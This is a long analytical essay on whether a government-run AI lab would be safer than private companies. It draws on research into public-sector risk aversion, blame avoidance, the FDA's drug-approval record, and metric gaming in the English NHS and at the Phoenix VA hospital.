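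Several findings favour selection, the explanation that risk-averse people choose public jobs rather than becoming risk-averse in them. Pfeifer (2011), in *Risk Aversion and Sorting into Public Sector Employment*, found evidence of this using a large German household survey and his own questionnaires for students, few of whom had worked long enough for a job to change them. Attitudes to career risk and unemployment mattered more than general attitudes to risk, which suggests that these people want secure jobs rather than to avoid risk in every part of life. Pfeifer also found that private employers paid risk-takers more and public employers did not, which gave risk-takers a financial reason to choose private jobs.

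In Chang's Korean data, the gap in property holdings existed when people started their careers and did not change significantly as they gained experience. Dutch public employees with long service were about as likely to choose the lottery ticket as newcomers. The gap between the sectors was clearest among people with less than ten years in their organisation, the opposite of what one would expect if the job slowly made people timid. However, the Dutch survey was carried out at a single point in time, so it compared newcomers with different people who had stayed for decades and could not show what those who left were like.

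To test socialisation properly, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Lee, Wang and Tai (2026) did this in *Individual Risk Aversion and Public Sector Socialization*, using answers from 2008 to 2018 in the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same people each year. They used a method called fixed effects, which compares each person with herself at other times. If a woman was already timid at 20, her timidity can't be mistaken for an effect of her later government job, because it is present in all her answers.

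Lee and colleagues found that years in the public sector had no separate effect on risk aversion once they accounted for total work experience. This adjustment matters because people who have worked longer in government have usually worked longer overall, and they may grow more cautious with age whoever employs them. The researchers did find signs that risk aversion rises gradually among long-term public employees, but the effect was small, and in further tests each person's risk aversion stayed stable over time. They concluded that risk aversion is mostly a lasting personal disposition, which the workplace changes only modestly.

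DIW Berlin's *COVID-19 Has Little Influence on Risk Preferences* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It describes an analysis of the same German panel in which people's attitudes to risk stayed largely stable during the pandemic, although they became more anxious and worried more about money. The pandemic was a much bigger shock than a new job, so it would be surprising if working in a government office changed those attitudes much.

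Weißmüller suggests instead that long service may lead employees to adopt public-sector norms, because a German official gains little when a gamble succeeds but may miss a promotion when it fails. Her experiment cannot settle whether service has this effect, since every public employee in it had spent a whole career in government. She may still be right about how officials behave at work. An official can learn which decisions annoy her boss while her attitude to her own savings stays the same for 20 years. The German panel would not detect this change in her behavior at work, which would look more like blame avoidance than risk aversion.

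### What this says about a state AI lab

A state lab would need people who know how to train large models, and most of them work for companies. In Chang's data, the 683 people who moved from the private sector to the public sector showed no significant preference for property, and they held more of their wealth in stocks. The 697 people who moved the other way still leaned towards property, although the statistical support was weaker. If people bring their attitudes to risk with them when they change jobs, a lab that recruited from AI companies would have roughly the attitudes of those companies, though people who hold stocks are not necessarily reckless with AI models.

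The cautious people in Pfeifer's data seem to want security, so a lab that offered permanent posts would attract more of them than one that hired researchers on two-year contracts. Supporters of an urgent national project would probably choose short contracts to bring in talent quickly, which would weaken the selection effect that is supposed to make government careful.

Pay might also matter. Dutch public employees who thought their salary was too low were more likely to choose the lottery ticket than those who were satisfied with their pay. They were also 14.6 percentage points less likely to give their reward to charity, compared with a difference of 5.5 points among private employees. Buurman and colleagues think many of the underpaid public employees felt they already gave enough to society through their work. AI researchers who took a large pay cut to join the government might come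 to feel the same way, although donating €11 is very different from making a decision about a dangerous model.

The lab could also be safer because of who chooses to work there. A researcher may give up a high salary at a company because its approach to safety worries her. If many recruits were like this, the lab could be more careful than the companies they left, even if none of them disliked financial risk. The comparisons of lotteries and savings would not detect this kind of caution.

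Averages are also a poor guide to the few people who would make the important decisions. Weißmüller's groups differed by about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, depending on the size of the reward. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen public employee would be more risk-averse than a randomly chosen private employee 56 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. A president who wants to win a race can deliberately choose a bold lab director from either sector.

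How bold that director is may also depend on how well the lab is doing. *Performance and Management in the Public Sector* (Nicholson-Crotty, Nicholson-Crotty and Fernandez, 2017) examined how an agency's success or failure affects its managers' choices. According to GovLoop, a website for government employees, the study used federal survey data from 2011 and 2013 and counted encouraging innovation and delegating decisions as risky. Managers in stable, middling organisations tended to avoid these risks, while managers who felt they had little to lose were readier to try something new. A director who believed a state lab was falling behind China might therefore be less cautious than the manager of a stable, middling organisation.

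The hardest inference is from choices about money to choices about public danger. In *Decision Biases and Heuristics Among Emergency Managers*, Roberts and Wernstedt (2019) surveyed officials who prepare American counties for disasters. Even in their own field, these officials were more cautious when the survey described outcomes as gains than when it described the same outcomes as losses, and most chose to gamble when they read about deaths. A lab director might therefore delay a training run if her staff say that waiting would preserve a good safety record, but gamble if they say that waiting means a certain loss of the lead over China.

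Officials may even be less cautious than the public. *Risk Management and Risk Avoidance in Agency Decision Making* suggests that public managers tend to see risks as something to manage, while citizens tend to think they are best avoided. Managing a risk is often sensible, since hospitals and other public services can't run without some risk. But many people who want a state AI lab hope its officials would refuse to go ahead with something risky, rather than go ahead with a plan to manage the risk.

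Risk aversion is also not a single trait that applies to every decision. In Weißmüller's sample, people's descriptions of their own attitude to risk correlated only weakly with their choices (about 0.12 to 0.14 in absolute value). Chang warns that someone who invests cautiously may take risks in other decisions. Chang also cites evidence that risk aversion makes employees who identify with their organisation less inclined to blow the whistle, so personal caution can work against safety. Officials' attitudes to lottery tickets can't show whether their caution would be aimed at preventing catastrophe or avoiding embarrassment.

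The measurements suggest that career civil servants are slightly more careful with their own savings and jobs than company employees are, mainly because cautious people choose secure work. They give little reason to expect a state lab to be more careful with a dangerous model, especially if it hired from AI companies and told its director to beat rivals. A better test would observe how public and private managers handle a danger to other people when their own careers are at stake. The imaginary epidemic came closest to this, and public managers were no more cautious than private ones.

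## Would officials guard against catastrophe or against embarrassment?

An official who fears for her career will try to prevent whatever could end it. This protects the public if the events that would end her career are also the ones that would do the most damage, but often they are not. The director of a state AI lab could lose her job within a week if its chatbot insulted a senator, while a flaw in how the lab stores its models might go unnoticed until long after she has retired.

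### Danger to the public and danger to the organisation

Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006), in *A theory of risk colonisation*, distinguish societal risks, which threaten the public, from institutional risks, which threaten an organisation's own standing. They argue that regulators who set out to manage societal risks increasingly focus on institutional ones. The two overlap, because an accident that hurts people usually also hurts the agency that failed to prevent it. But a harmless event that looks bad can also damage an agency's standing, while a harmful event may not if nobody traces it back to the agency.

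In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) similarly distinguishes primary risk from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are seriously wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation over them. Power thought that professions, insurers and governments were becoming preoccupied with their own risks at the expense of the people they were meant to protect. His evidence for this trend was thin. He started from his own reading of 20 years of accountancy magazines, which he admitted was impressionistic. The distinction is useful even if he was wrong about the trend.

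Power's best example is the Brent Spar, an old oil installation in the North Sea that Shell planned to sink in 1995. According to Power, calculations showed that disposal at sea would do the least environmental harm, but campaigners organised boycotts of Shell's petrol stations, especially in Germany, and Shell lost money. An executive whose only lesson from this was to avoid boycotts would choose disposal on land next time, even if it did more environmental harm.

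Power also points out that a small event, such as a minor fine, can badly damage an organisation once the press and the courts take it up. Staff at a state AI lab might therefore spend much more time removing rude jokes that newspapers would print than working on a fault that no journalist would understand.

Protecting a state lab's reputation could sometimes make the public safer. If the public stopped trusting the lab, Congress might cut its budget, and if it really was the safest lab available, the cut would make everyone less safe. Power accepts a version of this argument for companies whose main asset is their brand. But a lab director is badly placed to judge when it applies, because she benefits personally from believing that what is good for the lab's reputation is good for the country.

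### Why an official's loss stops growing

A director who fails can lose her job and her reputation, and in an extreme case she might go to prison, but there is little more that anyone can take from her. If an accident that killed 100 people would end her career, one that killed 100,000 could do no further damage to it. Above a certain level of harm, fear of blame therefore gives her no additional reason to prevent worse harm, even though the public has much more to lose.

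Rare events widen the gap because they may happen after the director has left. Suppose a flaw is equally likely to cause a disaster in each of the next 20 years and she serves for four. If nobody would pursue her after she left, only a fifth of the danger falls in the period when she could lose her job over it. Failures to act are also harder to see than bad actions. When a model produces something offensive, people ask who approved it, but nobody asks about a safeguard the lab never built until it is needed.

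An example with made-up numbers shows how large the gap can become. A lab can take only one of two precautions. Precaution A removes a 10 per cent chance of an embarrassing output, which would do 1 unit of harm. Precaution B removes a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe, which would do 1,000,000 units. Either event would end the director's career if she were blamed for it. She is equally likely to be blamed in both cases, and the example treats blame as certain to keep the arithmetic simple.

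| Average loss prevented | Precaution A | Precaution B |
|---|---|---|
| To society, in units of harm | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 |
| To the director, in careers | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 |
| To the director, if an audit catches a skipped B half the time | 0.1 | about 0.5 |

B is worth 10,000 times as much to society as A. But if the director thinks only about blame, she will choose A, which is worth 100 times as much to her.

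Suppose an outside auditor checks whether the lab has taken precaution B and has a 50% chance of catching the lab if it hasn't. If getting caught would also end the director's career, her expected loss from skipping B is about half a career. B is now worth about five times as much to her as A, although the chance of a catastrophe hasn't changed. The audit works because people can blame her for skipping the precaution, which they can discover this year, as well as for a catastrophe, which will probably never happen while she is director.

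She will choose B over A only if the penalty following the auditor's report is at least about a fifth as bad for her as losing her career. If the report led only to a reprimand one-tenth as bad, her expected loss from skipping B would be about 5 per cent of a career, and she would go back to A. The auditor also has to know that B matters, and can't check for a precaution against a danger nobody has thought of.

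The example leaves out the director's conscience, which could reverse the result. Suppose she also cares about harm to the public in proportion to its size. She would then choose B even without an audit, as long as preventing one unit of harm was worth more to her than about one ten-thousandth of her career. Many officials would value it at far more than that. But people rarely feel a million times worse about a harm that is a million times larger, and they easily treat a 0.1 per cent chance as zero. A director dealing with complaints about yesterday's offensive output may never compare the two precautions.

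The heads of private AI companies also have a limited amount to lose. A company that causes a disaster can go bankrupt, and its shareholders lose no more than they invested. So the limit on an official's loss is no reason to prefer companies. If anything, executives have more reason to gamble, because they can become very rich if the gamble succeeds, while an official usually keeps the same salary.

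### Officials who decide so as to avoid complaints

Embarrassment often begins with a complaint, so it matters who is able to complain. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, working paper 2007, journal article 2009) models officials who want to do a good job but also care what their peers and future employers think of them. Leaver quotes a British hospital manager who had no intention of "making a mistake that someone can criticize me on". She shows how this attitude can make officials favour whoever is able to expose their mistakes, rather than make them more careful.

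In her model, a regulator decides whether to review an electricity company's prices. The regulator should be tough and order a review if the company's costs have fallen, but be generous and leave it alone if they have risen. The company knows its costs, while the regulator has only an imperfect signal of them, which is right more often for a capable regulator than for a weak one. The company lets it be known that it will complain in public if the regulator is tough by mistake, but keep quiet if the regulator is generous by mistake.

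The regulator tries to maximise

W × (chance of a good decision) + δ × (expected μ)

where W is the satisfaction she gets from deciding well, μ is the probability that observers assign to her being capable, and δ is the weight she puts on her reputation.

Suppose capable regulators read the company's costs correctly 90 per cent of the time and weak ones 60 per cent of the time, and observers think the regulator is equally likely to be either. If all regulators follow their signals, observers learn nothing from a generous decision, so μ stays at 0.5. A tough decision that proves right raises μ to 0.6, and one that proves wrong lowers it to 0.2. If a capable regulator gets a signal that costs have fallen and is tough, she can therefore expect μ to average 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, which is better than 0.5. A weak one can expect only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44. A weak regulator who cares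 enough about her reputation will therefore sometimes leave the company alone even though her signal favours a review.

Weak regulators won't be generous to companies every time. If they were, observers would treat toughness as proof of ability, and weak regulators would want to be tough again. Leaver finds that they end up being tough sometimes and generous at other times, so companies get generous treatment more often than they should.

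The direction of the bias depends on which mistakes the interested party exposes. If the company complained only about generous mistakes, weak regulators would be too tough. If it revealed both kinds of mistake, they could not avoid exposure by favouring one side, and the bias would disappear. In a state AI lab, a general who wanted a new model might complain about a delay that turned out to be unnecessary and say nothing about a hasty approval that happened to end well. The less confident safety officials would then approve too many models. If only campaigners who feared accidents could expose mistakes, the same officials would delay too many.

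Leaver tested her model against the theory of "capture", in which companies win regulators over with favours. Capture should be easier when regulators serve long terms, because a company has more time to build trust with them. Her model predicts the opposite. A regulator with a short term will soon need another job, so she should worry more about her reputation. Leaver gives the weight on reputation as

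δ = 1 / [(1 + i)^(T + 1) − 1]

where T is the length of the term in years and i is the rate at which the regulator discounts the future. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, cutting the term from ten years to five raises δ from about 1.4 to 2.9. Pennsylvania made exactly this cut in 1986.

She used records on 99 electricity companies in 39 American states from 1982 to 1990. Reviews became rarer everywhere, but they fell most in the five states that changed their regulators' terms, mostly by shortening them. The share of companies facing a new review fell from 64 per cent to 5 per cent in those states, and from 57 per cent to 24 per cent in states that kept long terms. Because so few states changed their terms, the difference was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. In a fuller analysis, moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review by about 6 percentage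 points on average. The increase was about 12 points for companies whose costs had fallen most, where a review would help customers, and zero for those whose costs had risen most.

Household electricity was also cheaper where terms were longer, by about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour for each additional year. Leaver converts this to about $20 a year for an average household, but that assumes a household used about 30,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly three times what American homes used at the time. The saving was probably closer to $6 a year.

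The results are strong evidence against capture but weaker evidence for Leaver's own explanation. Regulators with longer terms may order more reviews because they have more experience. Leaver replies that reviews dropped soon after states shortened the terms, when the regulators were still as experienced as before. But she says that a proper test would follow individual regulators over time, which she did not do. The yearbooks she used also did not consistently record whether the regulator or the company had asked for a review.

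If Leaver is right, short contracts at a state AI lab would have another drawback besides making the lab less appealing to cautious people. A researcher on a two-year contract who expects to return to an AI company will care what that company thinks of her. If people there would laugh at her for stopping a training run over a false alarm, she has a reason to let the run continue. For this reason, Leaver warns against putting mid-career professionals into short-term posts and sees a place for older career civil servants. She doesn't recommend jobs for life, because companies might start trying to win over regulators who stayed long enough.

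### Thalidomide and the drug lag

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a good place to test these ideas because it decides when a risky product is safe enough to sell, and people notice one of its two possible mistakes much more than the other. If it approves a harmful drug, some of the victims can be identified and newspapers write about them. Patients who die because it delayed a good drug die of their disease, and few of their families learn that a treatment was waiting for approval. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market foundation FEE, calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard" and argues that the FDA is far too conservative because they go unnoticed. A Mercatus Center publication also argues that fear of blame for approved products has made the agency too cautious.

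Much of the FDA's reputation for caution comes from its handling of thalidomide. A German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries prescribed it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children. In 1960, the US application went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, who repeatedly refused to approve it because she thought the safety data were inadequate and wanted to know more about reports of nerve damage. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, but the manufacturer had already given samples to doctors, and some American children were affected.

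Fear of blame doesn't explain Kelsey's decision well. Nobody yet knew about the birth defects, so nobody could have blamed her for missing them, and the manufacturer kept complaining to her and her superiors about the delay. An official of the kind Leaver describes would have been tempted to approve the drug, but Kelsey was careful despite the complaints. In 1962 President Kennedy gave her a medal, and Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe. From then on, FDA reviewers knew the public would remember them for approving a harmful drug rather than for delaying a good one.

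Critics soon argued that the agency had become too slow. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many useful drugs had reached British patients years before they reached Americans, a delay he called the "drug lag". The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. He argued that patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they had gained from avoiding bad ones. Defenders of the law replied that the number had started to fall before 1962 and had fallen in other countries too.

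Both sides could find support in practolol, a British heart drug that critics of the FDA said could save thousands of American lives a year. British doctors prescribed it from 1970, but within a few years it had damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use. The FDA had never approved it, so its slowness spared Americans those injuries. But practolol was a beta-blocker, and drugs of that class turned out to prevent deaths after heart attacks. Some Americans probably died while the FDA waited for better evidence and safer beta-blockers.

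The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives a more favourable account of the FDA's concern for its image in his 2010 book *Reputation and Power*. He argues that the agency's power over drug companies came largely from its reputation, among doctors, scientists, politicians and patients, for competence and for protecting the public. Its officials had to keep earning that reputation, and scientists could check some of their work. This is better than the situation Power describes, in which an organisation protects its reputation instead of doing its job. The difference depends on the audience, because an agency has to do more to earn experts' respect than to avoid bad headlines.

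Carpenter had also found, in earlier research, that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with richer patient groups and more press coverage. Deaths from delay were therefore sometimes visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later created quicker routes to approval for serious diseases. Officials could expect to be blamed for delay once patients could show that it was killing them.

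### Is the FDA too cautious?

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) conclude that whether the FDA is too cautious depends on the disease. A clinical trial can go wrong by making a useless drug look effective or by making an effective drug look useless. Under the usual threshold, about 2.5 per cent of useless drugs would pass by luck. A looser threshold lets more useless drugs through but rejects fewer good ones. Isakov and colleagues estimated the harm from each mistake using data on how much death and disability various diseases cause in the United States, then looked for the threshold with the lowest expected harm.

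For pancreatic cancer, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, about ten times the usual one. At that level, roughly a quarter of useless drugs would pass, but patients with a terminal illness and no existing treatment have little to lose from a useless drug and a lot to gain from one that works. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. By this calculation, the usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

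Critics of the FDA would expect the result for pancreatic cancer but not the one for prostate cancer, because an agency that feared only bad approvals should be too strict with every disease. Together, the results look more like the effect of applying one number to very different diseases. Fear of blame could still be part of the reason, since a fixed rule is easy to defend.

But the 2.5 per cent threshold is also a convention among scientists who have no officials to protect, so blame avoidance isn't needed to explain it. The FDA is also more flexible than a single threshold implies, because it can approve drugs for serious diseases on early evidence such as shrinking tumours. A state AI lab could make the mistake of applying a uniform threshold to all its models. That threshold might be far too strict for a translation tool and far too lax for a model that could help someone design a virus.

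### What happened when the FDA had deadlines

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency agreed to targets for how quickly it would decide on new drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or within six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Because Congress and the companies could now measure delay, the targets give a rough test of what the same agency does when people can blame it for being slow.

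Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that an FDA official also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, which would leave few others to compare them with. Carpenter admitted some errors but said the FDA's records contained errors too. In his corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the 88 drugs approved near deadlines between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 per cent chance of later being flagged for severe safety problems, which he maintained was higher than the risk for other drugs.

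Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data. They found that decisions clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had higher rates of market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that this analysis still contained clear errors and left out obvious differences between drugs that could explain the result. For example, a drug with confusing trial results might take reviewers right up to the deadline and be more dangerous, in which case a later deadline would not have made it safer.

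That problem is smaller in a study of approval dates by Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, which found that agencies around the world approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. In the United States, 15 per cent of all approvals come in December, nearly twice the average for the other months, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Drugs approved at these times led to more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially when reviewers had rushed them most. It is hard to see why riskier drugs would tend to be ready just before Christmas, unless companies with weak drugs time their applications that way.

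These calendar dates are not official deadlines, and Cohen and colleagues explain the surge as "desk-clearing", the habit of finishing work before a break. This counts against the view that fear of approving a bad drug dominates what FDA reviewers do. Reviewers terrified of another thalidomide would not become less careful in December. They may be most careful about dangers they can picture and less careful about the small added risk from reading a file too quickly, which nobody will trace to them.

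Defenders of the FDA's caution can also use this evidence. If hurried reviews led to deaths and injuries, slower reviews must have prevented some. The agency's slowness kept practolol off the American market, and Kelsey's refusal prevented a disaster that other rich countries suffered. A full assessment would have to subtract the patients who died waiting, and disagreement over how many did is the main reason the drug-lag dispute has lasted 50 years. But the critics are wrong if they think the agency's caution protected only its officials.

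Drugs are also an easier case than AI. Thalidomide was both a catastrophe and an embarrassment. The injuries appeared within months of a mother taking the drug, doctors could connect the two, and everyone knew who had approved it. Fear of blame is most useful against dangers like that. A model that gave lethal medical advice to thousands of people would be similar, and a state lab's director would have a strong reason to test for it. She would have less blame to fear from a fault that researchers unknowingly passed from one model to the next for several years. Also, the FDA mainly decides what companies may sell, while a state lab could use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone outside knew it existed.

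### When falling behind is the visible failure

If a state lab were told to beat China, its most visible failure could be losing the lead. When a Chinese company releases a strong model, commentators compare its scores with those of American models within days, and members of Congress could ask the lab's director why its model is worse. The director would have no comparable score for the accidents the lab had prevented. The FDA's review deadlines similarly made its delays easy to count, although missing a deadline is much less embarrassing than losing a race with a rival power.

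American politicians have blamed officials for losing such races before, even when the country was not losing. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy attacked the Eisenhower administration for allowing a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union ahead in long-range missiles. The United States was in fact ahead, but the government's best evidence was secret, which made the charge harder to answer. The director of a classified AI project could have the same difficulty if someone accused her of falling behind.

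The Soviet missile programme shows how fear of being late can make work less safe. In October 1960, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin was under pressure to test a new missile, the R-16, before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Technicians worked on the fully fuelled rocket on the launch pad, and Nedelin sat nearby to hurry them along. An engine ignited, and the fire killed him and scores of others. The Soviet government announced that he had died in a plane crash and did not admit the truth until 1989. Missing the deadline would have embarrassed Nedelin in front of his superiors, while secrecy protected the programme from public blame for the accident.

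A race could affect the director's choice, as another example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a training run carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Pausing for three months of experiments would remove that risk, but carries a 20 per cent chance that China visibly takes the lead. If either outcome would end the director's career, pausing is 20 times as likely to end it as going ahead. But if the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad for the public as losing the lead, the expected harm to the public from going ahead is 50 times that from pausing.

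The second half of that calculation depends on how bad it would be to lose the lead, and many people disagree about that. Aschenbrenner thinks whoever leads in AGI will have a decisive military advantage. If losing the lead would be as bad as the catastrophe, the pause would be worse for the public as well, and the director's fear of blame would rightly push the lab to move faster. It still would not make the lab more cautious, which is what supporters of the argument from timid civil servants hope for.

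A race also gives the director a better excuse for an accident than for a delay. In Hood's account, people blame an official only if they think the harm was avoidable. After an accident, she can say that stopping would have handed the lead to China, and the president who told her to hurry has good reason to agree. If she pauses and China overtakes her, her critics will point first to the pause, and she may have only an ambiguous test result to justify it. A very visible AI disaster could change this, as thalidomide changed what Americans expected of the FDA.

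Fear of blame would still encourage some precautions. If Chinese spies stole the lab's best model, the director would have to explain both a security failure and a lost lead, so she would have a strong reason to spend money on guards, encryption and background checks. She would have much less reason to spend three months finding out why a model behaved strangely in a test. Her lab could be well protected against theft while she still knew little about whether its models would do what she told them.

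## When does fear of blame produce paperwork instead of safety?

A lab director and staff who expect to defend themselves after an accident need proof that they were careful, and the easiest proof to produce is a document. Suppose an engineer at a state AI lab has a week to examine a new model. She can run all 200 tests that the lab's rules require, or run half of them and spend the rest of the week investigating odd behaviour that a colleague noticed. She runs all the tests, because then she can show investigators a complete set of results even if the odd behaviour causes an accident. If she skipped 100 tests and something went wrong, she would have to explain why.

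A manager at the lab can't watch every engineer and judges them mostly by the records they submit. The engineers notice which work leaves a record and do more of it. After a few years, they may be working to raise the percentage of safety tests completed. The manager may then correctly tell Congress that the lab completed 98 per cent of its tests, but present this as a measure of how safe the models are.

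Many procedures do prevent accidents. A pilot's checklist catches errors that crews have made before, such as trying to take off with the wing flaps in the wrong position, in time to correct them. One way to tell whether a procedure is useful is to imagine that nobody kept a record of it. It would still be worth checking the flaps, but not signing a form to confirm that you had considered all relevant risks.

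### How often managers protect themselves

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"), surveyed 950 managers at six levels of a large German public administration. They defined a defensive decision as one in which a manager passes over the option that is best for the organisation and chooses one that protects her. They asked each manager how many of her ten most important decisions in the past year "had a defensive component". The average answer was 2.5. Eighty per cent admitted to at least one such decision, and 17 per cent said that at least half were defensive.

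A decision can have a defensive component without being a deliberately worse choice, so some managers may have counted decisions they would have made anyway. It is also unclear how representative the sample was, because the survey relied on managers to forward the invitation to the managers below them. It probably reached between 1,500 and 2,700 of about 20,000 managers. Artinger and colleagues think their figures are too low, because people under-report defensive decisions and bosses who feared embarrassing answers may not have forwarded the email. But managers who were fed up with the organisation may have been keener to reply, which would push the figures up.

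The managers gave 298 usable examples. In 35 per cent of them, someone wanted to avoid conflict, usually with colleagues or subordinates. One manager kept a senior team member despite expecting him to do serious harm, and some services stalled for 16 months. In another 19 per cent, managers gave in to pressure from above, for instance by hiring an internal candidate they thought was worse. Lack of staff or other resources accounted for 13 per cent.

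Few of these examples involve paperwork, and few involve the public. Managers whose work elected politicians directly influenced reported about as many defensive decisions as other managers. This fits poorly with the idea that public scrutiny makes officials careful, since these managers seem to have worried more about the people they saw every day than about the public.

Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams responded to an error by looking for its cause rather than for someone to blame. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and the survey can't show which came first. A later experiment, reported in *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025), gave 315 managers workplace scenarios. Defensive decisions increased when people both felt unsafe admitting mistakes and had a leader who was not open with them. UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself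 in the Workplace* (2025) objects that the hypotheses seem to concern correlation rather than cause. That objection is weaker if the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, although the managers were still responding to imaginary workplaces.

Artinger and colleagues also point out that a defensive decision can be reckless. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some investors bought assets they thought were overpriced because everyone else was buying them. A lab director could likewise release a model she had doubts about because every rival had released something similar.

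### Targets in the English health service

Christopher Hood, who classified the strategies of blame avoidance, also studied what happened when a government blamed managers for poor scores. From 2001, the English National Health Service (NHS) published a star rating for each NHS organisation, based on about 50 measures. Managers with poor results risked being publicly shamed and sacked. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) called this system "targets and terror".

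Fear did get results. From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. Once the target counted towards the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was recorded as waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10, 16 and 22 per cent.

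Some of the improvement happened only on paper. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. One pattern was a suspicious number of responses recorded at eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour limit for emergency departments. Officially, 96 per cent of emergency patients were in and out within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said they were.

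In the worst example, a hospital eye department met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. They suggest that the lack of audits may have suited the government, which wanted to announce that hospitals had met their targets. A president who had promised the public a safe AI lab might be similarly reluctant to check the lab's figures. But some staff behaved well despite the pressure. St George's hospital in London twice drew attention to bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme and voluntarily suspended the work.

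### The Phoenix waiting lists

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for veterans. In the early 2010s it wanted new patients to get an appointment within 14 days and wrote this goal into employees' performance contracts. In 2012, about 2,700 new patients were waiting for care at its Phoenix hospital. The next year the hospital's director, Sharon Helman, announced a "Wildly Important Goal" of faster access to primary care, and managers put up posters showing how each clinic was doing.

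The first version of the goal used the "third-next available" appointment, a common measure that ignores the first two free slots because they may be open only because of cancellations. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) describes how staff could improve this figure without treating anyone sooner, by canceling appointments, leaving slots empty or holding back requests from new patients. In August 2013 the average fell to about 12 days, its lowest level, while about 1,200 veterans were on the electronic waiting list without an appointment.

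Helman then switched to measuring the share of new patients who saw a doctor within 14 days of a clerk creating their appointment. A veteran who waited ten weeks for a clerk to create an appointment and saw a doctor ten days later could count as a success. Many requests never reached the official list. Staff printed them out and left them in drawers, sometimes for weeks. Of the 79 employees the inspectors interviewed about scheduling, 30 said they had entered the wrong date for when a patient wanted to be seen, which made the wait appear to be zero days.

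Some employees objected. In July 2013, after Helman's office emailed everyone about its "extraordinary" progress, a programme analyst replied that patients were waiting six to 20 weeks for someone to create an appointment. He called this "unethical and a disservice to our Veterans". People at an ethics meeting recommended publishing the number of patients on the waiting list next to the successes. The hospital didn't do so at the time, saying it was still introducing the list in some clinics.

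From 2010 to 2012, the Phoenix VA hospital answered "yes" to 36 of 38 questions about whether it followed the VA's scheduling rules. But the VA Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Summary of Investigation* (2017) found that the hospital had never fully complied. Each year the hospital certified that schedulers checked a list of newly enrolled patients every day. Managers later said they had not known the list existed, although one analyst had looked at it a few times. In April 2014, there were 1,138 veterans on the list, who had waited an average of 200 days. A regional official knew the hospital wasn't complying but never asked why it kept certifying that it was.

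In February 2014 a whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting for appointments, and Congress took up the case in April. In May the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) gave the first results. That review and the full report in August showed how much the hospital's figures differed from patients' experience.

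| Measure, 2013 | Hospital's figure | Inspectors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait of 226 sampled new patients | 24 days | 115 days |
| Share of those patients who waited more than 14 days | 43% | about 84% |
| New patients seen within 14 days (August) | 50% | about 16% |
| All primary care patients seen within 7 days of the date they wanted (June to August) | 86% | about 59% |

Inspectors eventually found more than 3,500 veterans who were waiting for appointments but were not on the official list. Many were on unofficial lists. The inspectors reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and identified 28 who had clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died. They could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths.

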